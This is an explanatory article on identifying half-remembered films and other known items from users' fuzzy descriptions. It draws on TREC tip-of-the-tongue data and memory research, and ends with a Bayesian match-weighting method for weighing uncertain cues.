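# Treating a user's fuzzy memory as noisy evidence in known-item search

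## What a half-remembered request contains

Known-item search is a search for one particular item that the searcher has encountered before or knows exists, such as last spring's email from the landlord or a film from childhood. Usually the searcher has a title or a name. Sometimes they can't recall the name or any other reliable identifier, and can offer only scenes, rough dates and impressions, some of them wrong. Information retrieval researchers call this a tip-of-the-tongue request. People take such requests to friends, online forums and now AI assistants.

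*Overview of the TREC 2023 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track*, by Arguello, Bhargav and colleagues, reprints as its example a ten-sentence request from a user of the film-identification forum I Remember This Movie. The user described a film seen in childhood, which turned out to be *War of the Worlds* (2005). The table gives the gist of each sentence and the kind of material in it.

| | What the user wrote, in short | Kind of material |
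|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remembers only one scene, will give as much detail as possible | Courtesy, with a general warning about the memory |
| 2 | Was very young, found it scary and missed most of it, so "probably not a children/family movie" | Viewing context; cue about the film; hedge |
| 3 | Watched it on a TV in someone's house, "I think" in 2006, so it had already left the cinemas | Viewing context; cue about the release date; hedge |
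| 4 | In English and in colour, "I'm pretty sure" | Cue about the film; light hedge |
| 5 | One or more giant robot-like things, "sort of sphere shaped" | Cue about the film; hedge |
| 6 | They destroy a city and pick people up in "giant net-like things i think" | Cue about the film; hedge |
| 7 | A father and daughter ("i think it was a daughter") get separated when a robot picks him up | Cue about the film; hedge |
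| 8 | A lot of red liquid, "quite possibly blood, but maybe something else?" | Cue about the film; hedge |
| 9 | The father gets back to the daughter in the end, "I think" | Cue about the film; hedge |
| 10 | Sorry for being vague, hopes someone can help | Courtesy |

A cue is one detail the user gives about the item or about when and where they encountered it. A hedge is wording that marks a cue as uncertain, such as "I think" or "maybe", and eight of the ten sentences have at least one. A false memory is a cue that the user sincerely remembers but that is untrue of the item they want. The machines in the film walk on three long legs, so "sphere shaped" is at best half right. The user doesn't mention the legs, which many people would call the machines' most striking feature.

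Unlike this user, another user of the same forum mentions an earlier failed search, in a request that TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, printed in the guidelines for its 2023 track on the problem. That user wanted a very rare, surreal science-fiction film and had already gone through the selections on a site called 366 Weird Movies without finding it. The user described the film as "possibly Russian" and leaned towards the 1960s or 70s, but allowed that it could be more recent. The answer was *On the Silver Globe*, which is Polish, so the user was right to hedge on the country. Andrzej Żuławski shot the film in the 1970s and it came out in 1988, so whether the user's guess at the decade is right depends on which date a database stores.

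### From a lost word to a lost film

The phrase "tip of the tongue" came into retrieval research from psychology, where it referred to words. In *The “Tip of the Tongue” Phenomenon* (1966), Brown and McNeill described an experiment in which they read dictionary definitions of 49 rare words, including "sampan" and "apse", to 56 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Students who felt sure they knew a word and felt they were about to recall it wrote down their guesses at its number of syllables and first letter, along with any words that came to mind as similar in sound or meaning.

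The students reported 360 such states. Brown and McNeill could score the guesses in 233 of them, because the student either recognised the word when the experimenters read it out or came up with a different word they had actually been looking for. Students guessed the first letter correctly 57% of the time. When looking for "sampan", they offered "Saipan" and "sarong" for the sound, and "barge" and "houseboat" for the meaning. Across all the targets, 49% of the words offered for their sound began with the correct letter, compared with 8% of those offered for their meaning. Brown and McNeill used the term "generic recall" for when a person cannot produce a word but can say what sort of word it is.

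Cleary and Schwartz (2025) point out in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States* that Brown and McNeill never put the same questions to students who had failed to recall a word and did *not* feel close to it, so they couldn't show that the feeling went with better partial knowledge. Later studies that made the comparison had mixed results. Koriat and Lieblich found in 1974 that people retrieved more partial information in the tip-of-the-tongue state. In 2023 Huebert and colleagues measured accuracy differently, as the share of offered fragments that were correct, and found no advantage. People in the state only offered more fragments. If that also holds for films and books, which shouldn't be assumed without a test, a user who feels the title is just out of reach will give an assistant more details, but each will deserve no more trust than usual.

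Retrieval researchers use "tip of the tongue" more loosely than the psychologists they borrowed it from. Arguello, Ferguson and colleagues (2021), in *Tip of the Tongue Known-Item Retrieval*, define it as the task of identifying something the searcher has seen, read or heard before but cannot name or otherwise reliably identify. The searcher doesn't need to feel that the name is about to come to them, or even to have ever known it. A small child who saw half of *War of the Worlds* on someone else's television may never have heard the title. Unlike Brown and McNeill's students, who were trying to recall a word they had once learned, many forum users are trying to learn for the first time the name of something they partly remember.

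The range of items has widened too. The TREC track began with films in 2023 and has since expanded to general topics, as Arguello, Diaz and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track*. *SciToT* (2026) applies the term "tip of the tongue" to scientific papers.

### What people put into a request

The fullest account of what such requests contain is the 2021 paper by Arguello and colleagues. They split 1,000 requests from I Remember This Movie into 8,030 sentences and labelled each sentence by hand, using 34 labels. A sentence could carry several labels. Two of the researchers did the labelling, after both had labelled the same 758 sentences to check that they agreed.

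The table lists the more common labels. The right-hand column covers only the 339 requests that the team later used in a retrieval test.

| What the sentence contains | Share of sentences | Share of requests with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| A scene | 36.5% | 89.7% |
| A physical object | 26.7% | 82.3% |
| The kind of production (film, TV film, miniseries) | 25.1% | 92.0% |
| A type of location, such as a castle | 18.4% | 73.7% |
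| The overall plot | 10.8% | 61.7% |
| When the user saw it | 8.6% | 57.8% |
| The release date | 5.4% | 43.4% |
| The medium (television, cinema, VHS) | 5.4% | 35.7% |
| Genre or tone | 5.4% | 34.8% |
| The language | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| A hedge | 35.4% | 88.5% |
| A courtesy | 10.8% | 51.6% |

Nearly every request (98.2%) describes a character. Most of the other details are visual, such as people, objects and places. Sound rarely comes up, with music and quoted dialogue each appearing in under 2% of sentences. Either people remember less of what they heard or they find it harder to put into words, and the labels don't show which. About two thirds of requests mention the viewing context. Those cues seem useless for a search engine that matches words against plot summaries, but a person can draw inferences from them. One user had seen the film in a film class, which suggests it was artistic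 or noteworthy. Another dated the viewing to about 2006 because they remembered watching *Hard Candy* around the same time.

Hedges appear in about 35% of sentences and nearly nine in ten requests. The exact percentage is uncertain because the two labellers agreed less on what counts as a hedge than on what counts as a scene (a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 against 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Still, only a great deal of disagreement would make hedging look rare.

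Users hedge some details more than others. Arguello and colleagues measured how often each label shared a sentence with a hedge, relative to chance, and release dates ranked highest. The paper reports the results as logarithmic scores, and base 2 is the only common base that fits them. Converted to shares, the scores imply that roughly 79% of sentences giving a release date contained a hedge, compared with about 67% for the country or region of origin, 66% for a real person connected with the film, and 57% for when the user watched it. Scenes, objects and characters are not on the list of labels that attract hedges, so users hedged them no more often than average.

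This pattern is awkward for anyone building a search, because users hedge most about the date, country and cast, which are the fields film databases store and let people filter by. Users hedge less when they describe scenes, such as a man in a cave with a sword or a car nearly hitting a beast, but databases usually don't record those details.

When users describe a failed search, they mention a real person's name in the same sentence about twelve times as often as chance would predict, because they have tried an actor's filmography and found nothing. Arguello, Bhargav and colleagues, in *Tip of the Tongue (TOT) Known-Item Retrieval Track*, quote a user looking for a comedy about an adventurer who helps to find a kidnapped girl. The user thought the actor was Bill Pullman but had found nothing like it among his credits. That failed search is evidence about the name, because if the user checked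 the credits properly, the actor was most likely someone else. The wording of a request can also settle very little, as when another user in the same slides says the film "was definitely in English; at least I think so".

These findings all come from film requests on one forum. The sample includes only requests whose askers had confirmed a correct answer, so it leaves out those with too little detail or too many errors for anyone to solve. The users were also writing for other people and may phrase their requests differently for a machine.

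### How often the details are false

An annotator can label a hedge from the request alone, but has to compare the request with the correct answer to label a false memory. Hagen, Wägner and Stein did this comparison in 2015 for 2,755 known-item questions from Yahoo! Answers. They found false memories in 240 of the questions (8.7%), as cited by Arguello and colleagues. Users mainly mixed up names, for example by naming the wrong actor.

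The 8.7% figure is a minimum for the share of those 2,755 questions that contain an error, because the annotators could establish an error only where they knew the answer and could check the detail against it. If a user misremembers the colour of a coat in one scene, and no web page mentions the coat, the error goes uncounted. So does almost any error about the viewing context, because other people rarely know where or with whom the user watched the film. The figure also counts questions rather than mistakes, so a request with twelve cues and three mistakes adds one to the total, just like a request with a single mistake. Most of the questions in that corpus were about finding a website again, and memories of a website may go wrong less often, or differently, than memories of a film from twenty years ago. For these reasons, we can infer very little from the figure about how far to trust any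 particular cue.

Unsolved questions are the bigger gap in the evidence, and there are many of them. Fröbe, Schmidt and Hagen (2023), in *A Large-Scale Dataset for Known-Item Question Performance Prediction*, collected 1.28 million questions posted between 2009 and 2022 to r/tipofmytongue, a Reddit forum. Their dataset, TOMT-KIS, includes an identified answer for 47% of them. To find the answers, they took questions that moderators had marked as solved and looked for a reply in which the asker wrote something like "solved", "thank" or "yes". In a check on a hundred questions, this rule was right 92% of the time and found 78% of the answers that existed. Correcting for both would put the share of answered questions at around 55%, though a hundred questions is a small sample for this correction.

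Films were the largest category, with about 226,000 questions, of which 52% were answered. Music had about 209,000, of which 46% were answered. Some users hedged even in their question tags. For example, the tag "2010s?" appears about 2,000 times.

Fröbe and colleagues reproduce a thread from the unanswered half in which a user wanted a video of people recreating a surgery scene from the television series *Grey's Anatomy*. After a week, the only response was a comment from someone who remembered the video and did not think it had anything to do with *Grey's Anatomy*. If the commenter was right, a false memory in the most searchable part of the request may have kept the video from being found. A count based on solved questions would not include this false memory. False memories are probably more common among unsolved questions than solved ones, since a wrong name makes a question harder to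 solve, but nobody can measure that without the answers.

### What a search engine does with such a request

The standard first tool is BM25, a formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. For the *War of the Worlds* request, it would favour pages containing words like "robot", "sphere" and "daughter", regardless of what the surrounding sentences meant. *'It's on the Tip of My Tongue'* (2022) tested BM25 on 15,000 requests for films and books and found it inadequate.

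BM25 has no way to represent doubt. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think the actor was Tom Hanks". BM25 gives rarer terms more weight, although the paper says, not quite accurately, that it weights all query terms equally. An actor's name is rare across a collection of film pages, so it gets more weight than "robot" or "daughter", and the "I think" in front of it doesn't change that. This works well when the user knows the name, but people mix up names, so BM25 gives the most weight to one of the details most likely to be wrong. Long requests add to the noise, and in one dataset of book requests the average length is 156 words.

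Many systems follow the first search with re-ranking, which reorders the results using a slower and more careful method. BM25 or some other fast method might fetch a thousand candidate answers. A language model then compares the request with each one, or with the most promising few, and can take a hedge like "I think" into account. Re-ranking cannot recover an item that the first search missed.

An assistant that uses tools like these can go wrong in two opposite ways. One is to take every cue as fact. Given the request for *On the Silver Globe*, such an assistant would search only Russian films of the 1960s and 70s and miss the right film, which is Polish. The user would probably get some other film with snow and strange costumes, and a confident explanation of why it fits.

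The other mistake is to dismiss the user's memory, either by ignoring whatever they hedged or by telling them the description is too vague to use. People hedge true details as well as false ones, so acting only on what the user is sure of discards both. When Arguello and colleagues deleted the hedged sentences from their requests, BM25 found fewer of the films. In the *War of the Worlds* request, eight of the ten sentences are hedged, and they contain the robots, the nets and the father looking for his daughter. In the other two, the user only promises as much detail as possible and apologises for being vague.

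## Which details people misremember and what their confidence tells

Avoiding both mistakes requires some idea of which details people tend to misremember, and how. Psychologists have studied how people remember films, stories and word lists, and how people confuse events from their own lives, but they have seldom studied people trying to name a film they half remember. Much of this research applies to tip-of-the-tongue requests, although most of the experiments tested memory after a far shorter delay than a forum user's.

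### What people keep of a film

In the closest experiment, *They saw a movie*, Furman, Dorfman and colleagues (2007) showed people a 27-minute sitcom episode once, without telling them to remember it. Separate groups then took the same test three hours, one week, three weeks, three months or nine months later. The test had 77 questions about moments roughly 20 seconds apart, each with a still from the scene as a reminder. Participants could type an answer, or press "Not Sure", choose between two answers and say how confident they were.

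Three months after the viewing, the 17 people in that group got about 70% of all the questions right. People who had never seen the episode got 53%, which is about what guessing would give. The typed answers give a better idea of what people remember. At three months, over 70% of typed answers about the main plot were correct, compared with 73% for the central couple's relationship and 62% for other dealings between characters. Only 45% of typed answers about minor details were correct, even though people had a picture of the scene in front of them and could say they weren't sure.

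One explanation is fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna. It holds that people store two separate traces of an event, one of its exact details and one of its gist, or underlying meaning, and that the exact trace fades faster. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* gives the example of a bank robbery, where the robber's red jacket is an exact detail and the robbery itself is the gist. Similarly, a reader of *Great Expectations* may remember for decades that an escaped convict secretly paid for the hero to become a gentleman, but forget the convict's name, Magwitch.

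The sitcom results fit the theory but don't establish that some kinds of content fade faster than others. How well people remembered the different kinds differed reliably only from three weeks onwards. But when Furman and colleagues tested whether the rates of forgetting differed, the result was not statistically significant, and the groups had only 8 to 17 people each. They also point out that viewers may have taken in less of some kinds of content to begin with. Either way, a user's memory of a minor detail deserves less trust from an assistant than their memory of the plot.

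People seem to forget characters' names faster than their roles in the plot. Furman and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Stanhope and others of people who had read a Dickens novel. After three months, readers could recall 45% of the characters' names and 45% of their roles. After more than three years, they could recall 35% of the roles but only 20% of the names. These figures count a blank as a failure, so the error rate among the names people do offer may be lower than 80%. They still suggest that a user will remember a description like "the sister who runs off with a soldier" for longer than the character's name.

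Exact wording is also easy to misremember. Earlier laboratory studies of sentences and stories, which Furman and colleagues also summarise, found that people remember the main themes better and for longer than verbatim quotes. For example, the most famous line from *Casablanca* is probably "Play it again, Sam", but nobody says it in the film, where Ilsa's actual line is "Play it, Sam."

When people get a detail wrong, they are more likely to have changed it than to have made it up. Davis, Alea and Bluck (2015), in *The Difference between Right and Wrong*, played 63 adults two three-minute stories about a couple, one set on a romantic evening and one on a holiday, and had them retell each story straight away. Changed details had a frequency of 12%, and invented ones 0.01%. Mostly, people left things out. An immediate retelling can't show what happens over ten years, when invention may become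 more common. But if the pattern holds even partly, a wrong detail will often be an altered version of a real one. A user who remembers a blue van in a film that has a green lorry is wrong about the colour and the type of vehicle, but right that there was a vehicle.

### Details that ought to have been there

People also add things that usually go with a theme. The standard demonstration is the Deese–Roediger–McDermott method, which uses word lists. James Deese published it in 1959, and Roediger and McDermott later revived it. In *Creating False Memories* (1995), they read six lists of 12 words to 36 students. One list included "table", "sit", "legs" and "cushion", but not "chair", the word that connects them. After each list, the students, who had been told not to guess, wrote down the words they were reasonably confident they had heard.

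Participants recalled 65% of the words on the lists. They also wrote down the theme word, which they had not heard, for 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of a list. Other wrong words appeared for only 14% of the lists. On a later recognition test, participants accepted 86% of the words they had heard, 84% of the theme words, and only 2% of unrelated words.

There are two main explanations, which *The Deese/Roediger–McDermott (DRM) illusion in short-term memory* describes as compatible. One is fuzzy-trace theory, in which people remember the gist of the list, and "chair" fits that gist perfectly. The other is that each word on the list also activates its associates in memory, so by the end "chair" is highly active and people mistake this for having heard it. Either way, memory errs predictably towards whatever is typical. A user looking for an English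 courtroom drama may mention the judge's gavel, although English judges don't use gavels and the film may not have shown one.

Roediger and McDermott wanted a reliable way to produce false memories, so they chose lists that had produced some of the most errors in Deese's experiment. The 40% figure is therefore not an error rate for ordinary memory. Even among lists designed for this purpose, some work far better than others, as Stadler, Roediger and McDermott found in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*. Film plots also have themes, but screenwriters don't leave the most typical object out of a scene to test whether viewers will falsely remember it.

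The false theme word came late on average, at about the seventh of the nearly nine words a student wrote down, and only 2% of false theme words came in the first fifth. This result probably doesn't transfer to users' requests, so it isn't a good reason to trust the opening of a request more than its end. The students were told to start with the last words they had heard, and a forum user may well build up to the best-remembered scene.

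People often add visual details when they remember a story. *Evidence for a visual bias when recalling complex narratives* compared memory for stories that people heard, stories they only watched, and stories with both sound and pictures. People misremembered fewer visual details after the purely visual stories than after the other two kinds. Listeners have to imagine how things look, and may later remember what they imagined as part of the story. Readers of novels could do the same. Someone looking for a book may describe the heroine's long red hair when the author never gave its colour, and searching the book's text for that detail would then find nothing.

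Sometimes many people share the same false detail. In *The Visual Mandela Effect as Evidence for Shared and Specific False Memories Across People*, Prasad and Bainbridge (2022) showed 100 adults three versions of each of 40 well-known logos and characters and asked them to pick the real one. They reported that for seven of the 40, including Mr. Monopoly, Pikachu and C-3PO, people picked one particular wrong version more often than the right one. Many people, for example, remember Mr. Monopoly with a monocle, which he doesn't have.

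Clearer Thinking, a group that repeats published psychology experiments, repeated this one with 389 people. Its *Report #8* (2024) found a mistake in the original statistics. After the correction, six of the seven images in the original data still passed the study's test. In the new data, all seven passed, as did Tom from *Tom and Jerry*. The published test statistics imply that 274 people chose the same wrong C-3PO and 85 chose the right one, while 210 chose the same wrong Mr. Monopoly and 168 chose the right one.

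People remember C-3PO as gold all over, though he has one silver shin in the original films. They seem to be filling in what is typical of a gold robot. But Prasad and Bainbridge found no difference in how people looked at the images that would explain the errors, and the cause remains unclear. For an assistant, agreement between people is weaker evidence than it seems. If three people on a forum remember the same monocle, they may all be making the same mistake, and web pages that repeat it will closely match the user's description.

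### True details in the wrong place

People can remember a detail accurately but attribute it to the wrong source. According to Marcia Johnson's source-monitoring framework, memories aren't labeled with their source, so people infer it from the memory's qualities. They tend to attribute vivid, detailed memories to experience, and memories with traces of thinking to imagination. They make mistakes when something they imagined or heard about from someone else is as vivid as an experience.

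People can remember a face from an event but attach it to the wrong action. *False recollection of the role played by an actor in an event* (Kersten, Earles and Upshaw, 2013) recounts a staged crime from the 1970s in which someone attacked a professor in front of his class of 141 students. Seven weeks later, investigators showed the witnesses six photos. Only 40% picked the attacker, and another 25%, including the professor, picked a bystander who had been at the scene. If the witnesses who missed the attacker had spread their choices evenly over the other five photos, each photo would have drawn at most 12%, so some of them must have picked the bystander because his face was familiar.

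Someone searching for a film can mix in details from a book, a trailer or a sequel. A user who has read *The War of the Worlds* and seen the 2005 film might ask for the film in which a warship rams one of the alien machines, which happens in the novel but not in that film.

In their own experiment on memory for who did what, Kersten and colleagues showed 32 young and 32 older adults short clips of two women doing something together, such as one putting a jacket on the other. Less than 15 minutes later, participants watched new clips and judged whether a woman was playing the same role as before. They were more likely to accept a wrong role if it had belonged to the other woman *in the same clip* than if it came from a different clip. They made these extra mistakes with high confidence, and a second experiment confirmed the pattern.

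The forum user who wanted *War of the Worlds* may have made a mistake of this kind. In the request, a robot separates the father from his daughter by picking him up, but in the film a machine seizes the daughter first, and the father then gets himself caught to reach her. Film characters are usually easier to tell apart than 96 undergraduates in six-second clips, so Kersten and colleagues' result may overstate how often viewers swap roles. But a swap does little damage to the rest of the memory, and an assistant that compares the request with a plot summary should allow for one.

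Memory researchers call a memory a "conjunction error" when its parts are all real but come from different events. Devitt, Monk-Fromont and colleagues (2015), in *Factors that influence the generation of autobiographical memory conjunction errors*, induced such errors in people's memories of their own lives. Twenty young adults each described 150 events from the past ten years and named a person, a place and an object for each. The researchers shuffled these details into 162 false combinations. Half kept two details from one event and swapped the third, while the other half took all three from different events. A week later, participants imagined an event for 108 of the combinations, spending half a minute on each. A week after that, they saw real and false combinations and had five seconds to decide whether each was real, imagined or new.

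Participants accepted 3.45% of the false combinations as real. The rate was 5.2% when only one detail had changed and 1.7% when all three came from different events, so errors were more likely when most of the details were right. Participants accepted a swapped object 8.0% of the time, a swapped place 3.4% and a swapped person 2.9%. Imagining the event raised the overall rate from 2.3% to 4.0%. When later asked to describe the events they had wrongly accepted, participants stood by 43% of them.

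The evidence that objects differ from the other details is weaker than it looks. The object always came last on the screen, so people in a hurry may have decided before taking it in. Devitt and colleagues also report that Burt, Kemp and Conway, who shuffled details from diaries about 13 years old, found that people most often accepted a changed place. Error rates were higher overall in the diary studies than in Devitt and colleagues' own. People accepted 13.2% of the false combinations in Burt, Kemp and Conway's study and 15.3% in Odegard and Lampinen's. This may be because the diary researchers kept their combinations plausible, while Devitt and colleagues shuffled theirs at random.

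Two films that share a plot can merge in memory more easily than two days of someone's life. *Armageddon* and *Deep Impact* both came out in 1998 and follow astronauts trying to stop an object from hitting the Earth. A user might ask for the film in which oil drillers fly into space and a giant wave drowns New York, combining the drillers from *Armageddon* with the wave from *Deep Impact*. No film matches the whole request, even though the user remembered both details correctly.

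Similar material doesn't always cause this confusion. In one condition of the sitcom experiment, people came back after three weeks and watched a different episode of the same series just before the test. They got 73% of the questions right, compared with 79% for people who hadn't, and the difference was not statistically significant. The group had only seven people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

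### How often people are right

Most of a user's details are likely to be true, even though the experiments above, taken alone, might suggest otherwise. Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020), in *The Truth Is Out There*, tested memory for two real events whose details they could check: a mask-fitting procedure that hospital employees had to go through and an audio-guided art tour that the researchers had designed. Seventy-four people took part, according to Discover's *The Surprising Accuracy of Memory*. Between two days and two years later, they described the event in their own words and in as much detail as they could.

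Between 93% and 95% of the details the researchers could check were correct. Older memories contained fewer details, but those details were no less accurate. Diamond (2021) adds in *How accurate is our memory?* that the team described the study to memory scientists and other academics and asked them to predict the result. On average, they predicted an error rate of over 50%, but the actual rate was 5% to 7%.

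People achieve this accuracy partly by leaving things out. At best, participants recalled about 25% of the experience, the Association for Psychological Science reports. This helps explain why people were right about 93% of the details they gave of an art tour but only 45% of the minor details of a sitcom. On the art tour, they chose what to mention and could leave out anything they were unsure of. In the sitcom test, the researchers chose the questions, and some participants typed answers they would never have volunteered. The sitcom viewers could have pressed "Not Sure", so this can't be the whole explanation, but it fits a broader difference between the two bodies of research. Researchers studying how memory fails design tests to cause errors, using missing theme words, shuffled details or doctored pictures, while those measuring how often it fails have to let people choose what to report.

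A user's first message to an assistant is much more like the art tour, because the user decides what to include. An answer to a follow-up question is more like the sitcom test. If the assistant asks what colour the car was, any colour the user gives will probably be less reliable than one they had mentioned unprompted. Questions can also introduce new errors.

Even a low error rate adds up over a long request. If each detail independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, a request with twelve details has a 46% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46). At 7% per detail, the chance is 58%. Similarly, 76% of Diamond's participants made at least one error. An assistant should therefore expect errors in many long requests, but still trust most of the details.

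For lost films, the error rate is probably higher than 5% to 7%. Diamond notes that his team tested memory in "clean" conditions, without misinformation, leading questions or other events that people could easily confuse with the right one. Someone who has seen a thousand films has many that are easy to confuse. Diamond's participants also knew which event they were describing, and two years is a short delay for this purpose. *Unsupervised Memorability Modeling from Tip-of-the-Tongue Retrieval Queries* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2025) found that in most genres, Reddit requests peak around eight to ten years after an item's release. It used the creation date of the item's Wikipedia page as the release date, which for an old film can be decades too late, and the user may not have seen the film when it was new. These figures therefore don't show how old the memories are, but many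 must be older than anything in the experiments.

People may misremember the order of events more than the events themselves. Baycrest, the Canadian institution where Levine works, reports that in a companion study, Diamond and Levine compared the order in which people remembered things with the true order, and younger adults tended to do better. The age groups had shown no such difference in accuracy about the details themselves. If a user says that a fire came before a wedding, the two events are better evidence than their order.

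### What confidence is worth

Confidence does carry information. When the sitcom viewers chose between two answers and said they were highly confident, they were right 98% of the time after three hours and over 80% of the time after nine months. They made highly confident choices about as often at nine months as at three hours, even though more of those choices were wrong. The 80% figure also overstates how much they remembered, because someone who knew 60% of the answers and guessed between the two options on the rest would score 80% on average.

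Typed answers lost accuracy faster over the months than answers chosen with high confidence, although Furman and colleagues had expected people to type only what they were surest of. Some typed answers were wrong after only three hours. Recognising the right answer is easier than recalling it, and a user who asks for help finding a half-remembered film has to recall every detail they give.

How well confidence indicates accuracy also depends on the type of error. Roediger and McDermott's students said they were "sure" about 75% of the words they had heard, 58% of the missing theme words and almost none of the other wrong words. Their confidence helped distinguish real memories from arbitrary errors, but hardly from plausible ones. Similarly, Prasad and Bainbridge and Clearer Thinking both found that confidence tracked accuracy more closely when they excluded the shared false images. If a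 user is certain that the detective in a 1940s thriller wore a trench coat, the certainty adds little evidence, because most people would imagine him in one. Certainty that he kept a pet otter is much stronger evidence, because nothing about thrillers would suggest that detail.

Eyewitness researchers have argued about confidence for decades because juries tend to believe confident witnesses. In a 2017 review, John Wixted and Gary Wells argued that a witness who picks a suspect from a fair lineup with high confidence is usually right, provided that police record the confidence at that first identification. By the time of a trial, confidence is a much weaker sign of accuracy, because the witness may have repeated the identification many times and learned that the police agree with it. Wells and Amy Bradfield had shown in 1998 that even brief feedback can inflate confidence. People who picked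 an innocent person from a set of photos and were told they had identified the suspect later remembered having been more certain than people who were told nothing.

Critics such as James Sauer, Matthew Palmer and Neil Brewer accept that more confident witnesses are more accurate on average. They object to relying on confidence in an individual case, because some highly confident witnesses are wrong even in well-run experiments. An assistant is in a better position than a jury, which has to reach a verdict, because it can give a confident cue extra weight and keep searching in case the cue is wrong.

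A lineup also tests recognition of a single face, usually soon after the event, and the witness explicitly rates their confidence. A forum user looking for a film gives a dozen details from years ago and writes "I'm pretty sure" next to some of them, perhaps only out of politeness. Still, the conditions that Wixted and Wells describe suggest that an assistant should keep the user's original wording. If the user first wrote "maybe a red car", and after seeing three suggested films writes "the red car", the later version isn't new evidence. The user may have repeated the detail until it felt certain, or picked it up from one of the suggestions. The first message isn't always an early report either, because many users have been telling friends about the same half-remembered film for years.

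Users hedge release dates more than anything else, and people often work out a date instead of remembering it. When Burt, Kemp and Conway's participants had to date the events in the shuffled diary entries, they reported reasoning from landmark events. The forum user who placed a viewing in about 2006, because it was around the time they watched *Hard Candy*, did the same. The "about" reflects some room for error in that reasoning, and is only weak evidence of how well the user remembers the film. The landmark is useful because an assistant can check when *Hard Candy* came out.

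### Cue by cue

The table below applies this evidence to the kinds of cues users give. None of the experiments tested an assistant, so all the advice in the last column is inference. In the other columns, "inference" marks a claim that goes beyond what the researchers measured.

| Cue | Likely error | Strength of the evidence | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | The user remembers the role but not the name, or gives one actor's name for another's | Moderate. Readers kept a novel's roles longer than its names, and mixed-up names were the main error in the Yahoo! Answers questions | Search both with and without the name, and keep the role or type of person |
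| Dates | The user works the date out from other events and lands some years off (inference) | Weak. People date events in their own lives by landmarks, but none of these experiments measured errors in release dates | Treat the date as a range, and check any landmark the user mentions |
| Plot events | The main events are right, but the user swaps who did what, changes the order or adds a scene from another film (the last is inference) | Good for the main plot over a few months, from Furman and colleagues. Moderate for swapped roles, from Kersten and colleagues. Inference for longer delays | Rely on the main events most, and accept a film in which the roles or the order differ |
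| Visual details | The user replaces an object or colour with another, or adds something typical of the genre | Moderate. The sitcom viewers did worst on jokes and minor details, and people share false memories of some images. Inference for films seen years ago | Trust odd details more than typical ones, and don't reject a film over a colour or a prop |
| Quotations | The sense is right and the words are wrong | Moderate for stories and sentences. Inference for film dialogue | Search for the meaning and the unusual words as well as the exact phrase |
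| Viewing context | The user attaches a real place, person or occasion to the wrong film (inference) | Weak. Devitt and colleagues and the diary studies show such errors for events in people's own lives, at rates from about 3% to 15% of false combinations | Use it to estimate when the user saw the film and how old they were, but never to rule a film out |

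## How to weigh each detail

People remember plots better than names, but an assistant needs more than that to choose between a film with the right actor and one with the right scene. It has to put both cues on the same scale, which it can do with Bayes' rule.

### From Bayes' rule to match weights

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds that a candidate item is the one the user wants. It multiplies those odds by the chance of seeing the evidence if the candidate is right, divided by the chance of seeing it if the candidate is wrong.

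Suppose the user names an actor and the assistant checks a candidate's cast list. If the candidate is the right film, the actor will be on the list whenever the user has remembered correctly, which has probability *m*. If it is some other film, the actor can only be there by coincidence, which has probability *u*. Finding the actor therefore multiplies the candidate's odds of being the right film by m/u. The probabilities of not finding the actor are 1 − m and 1 − u, so the actor's absence multiplies the odds by (1 − m)/(1 − u).

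With several independent cues, the assistant multiplies all the ratios together. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and base 2 gives an answer in bits. One bit doubles a candidate's odds, minus one bit halves them, and ten bits multiply them by about a thousand. The match weight of a cue is the number of bits that it adds to a candidate's odds or takes away:

- if the candidate agrees with the cue, log₂(m/u)
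- if it disagrees, log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u))

When m equals u, both weights are zero, because the right film is no more likely to match than any other.

This method comes from work on official records. Fellegi and Sunter (1969), in *A Theory for Record Linkage*, studied how to decide whether records in two files belong to the same person when people misreport their names and clerks make copying errors. They credited the geneticist Howard Newcombe with reaching a similar approach by intuition. They proved that, for given acceptable rates of false links and missed links, scoring pairs by m/u and setting two cut-offs leaves as few pairs as possible undecided. A person then has to examine the undecided pairs, much as an assistant can ask the user.

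Their formulas give more weight to agreement on a rare surname than on a common one. MoJ Analytical Services, a data team at the UK's Ministry of Justice, makes the same point with dates of birth. In a population whose ages span about 30 years, about one in 10,000 random pairs of people share a date of birth, while about half share a sex. Agreement on date of birth can therefore add as much as 13 bits of evidence, and agreement on sex at most one.

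A hard filter removes every item that fails to meet a search condition, which corresponds to m = 1 in this model. If the user cannot be wrong, then 1 − m is zero, a disagreement has a weight of minus infinity, and no other evidence can bring the candidate back. Fellegi and Sunter proposed comparing only records whose surnames sounded alike, because two files of 100,000 records each make 10 billion pairs, too many for the computers of 1969. They recognized that this filter loses every true match whose surnames sound different, and they showed how to add those losses to the rate of missed links.

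### Two films and three cues

Imagine a user who remembers an actor, a distinctive scene and a decade. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Cue | m | u | Weight if the film agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named actor | 0.7 | 0.002 | +8.45 | −1.73 |
| Distinctive scene | 0.9 | 0.001 | +9.81 | −3.32 |
| Decade | 0.8 | 0.2 | +2.00 | −2.00 |

Film A has the right actor and decade but lacks the scene. Its total is 8.45 + 2.00 − 3.32 = 7.13 bits. Film B has the scene and the decade but a different actor, which gives 9.81 + 2.00 − 1.73 = 10.08 bits. The difference of 2.95 bits favours film B by nearly 8 to 1.

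Filtering on the actor would have excluded film B. With these numbers, that filter removes the right film 30% of the time. Filtering on all three cues is worse, because the right film passes only if the user is right about all of them, and the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 50%.

Now suppose the user is sure of the actor, so m rises to 0.95. Agreement on the actor rises to 8.89 bits and disagreement falls to −4.32. Film A is now barely ahead, with 7.57 bits to film B's 7.49. Film B leads until m reaches about 0.947. In a case like this, an assistant therefore only needs to judge whether the user is right about the actor more often or less often than 19 times in 20, and doesn't need a precise figure for their reliability.

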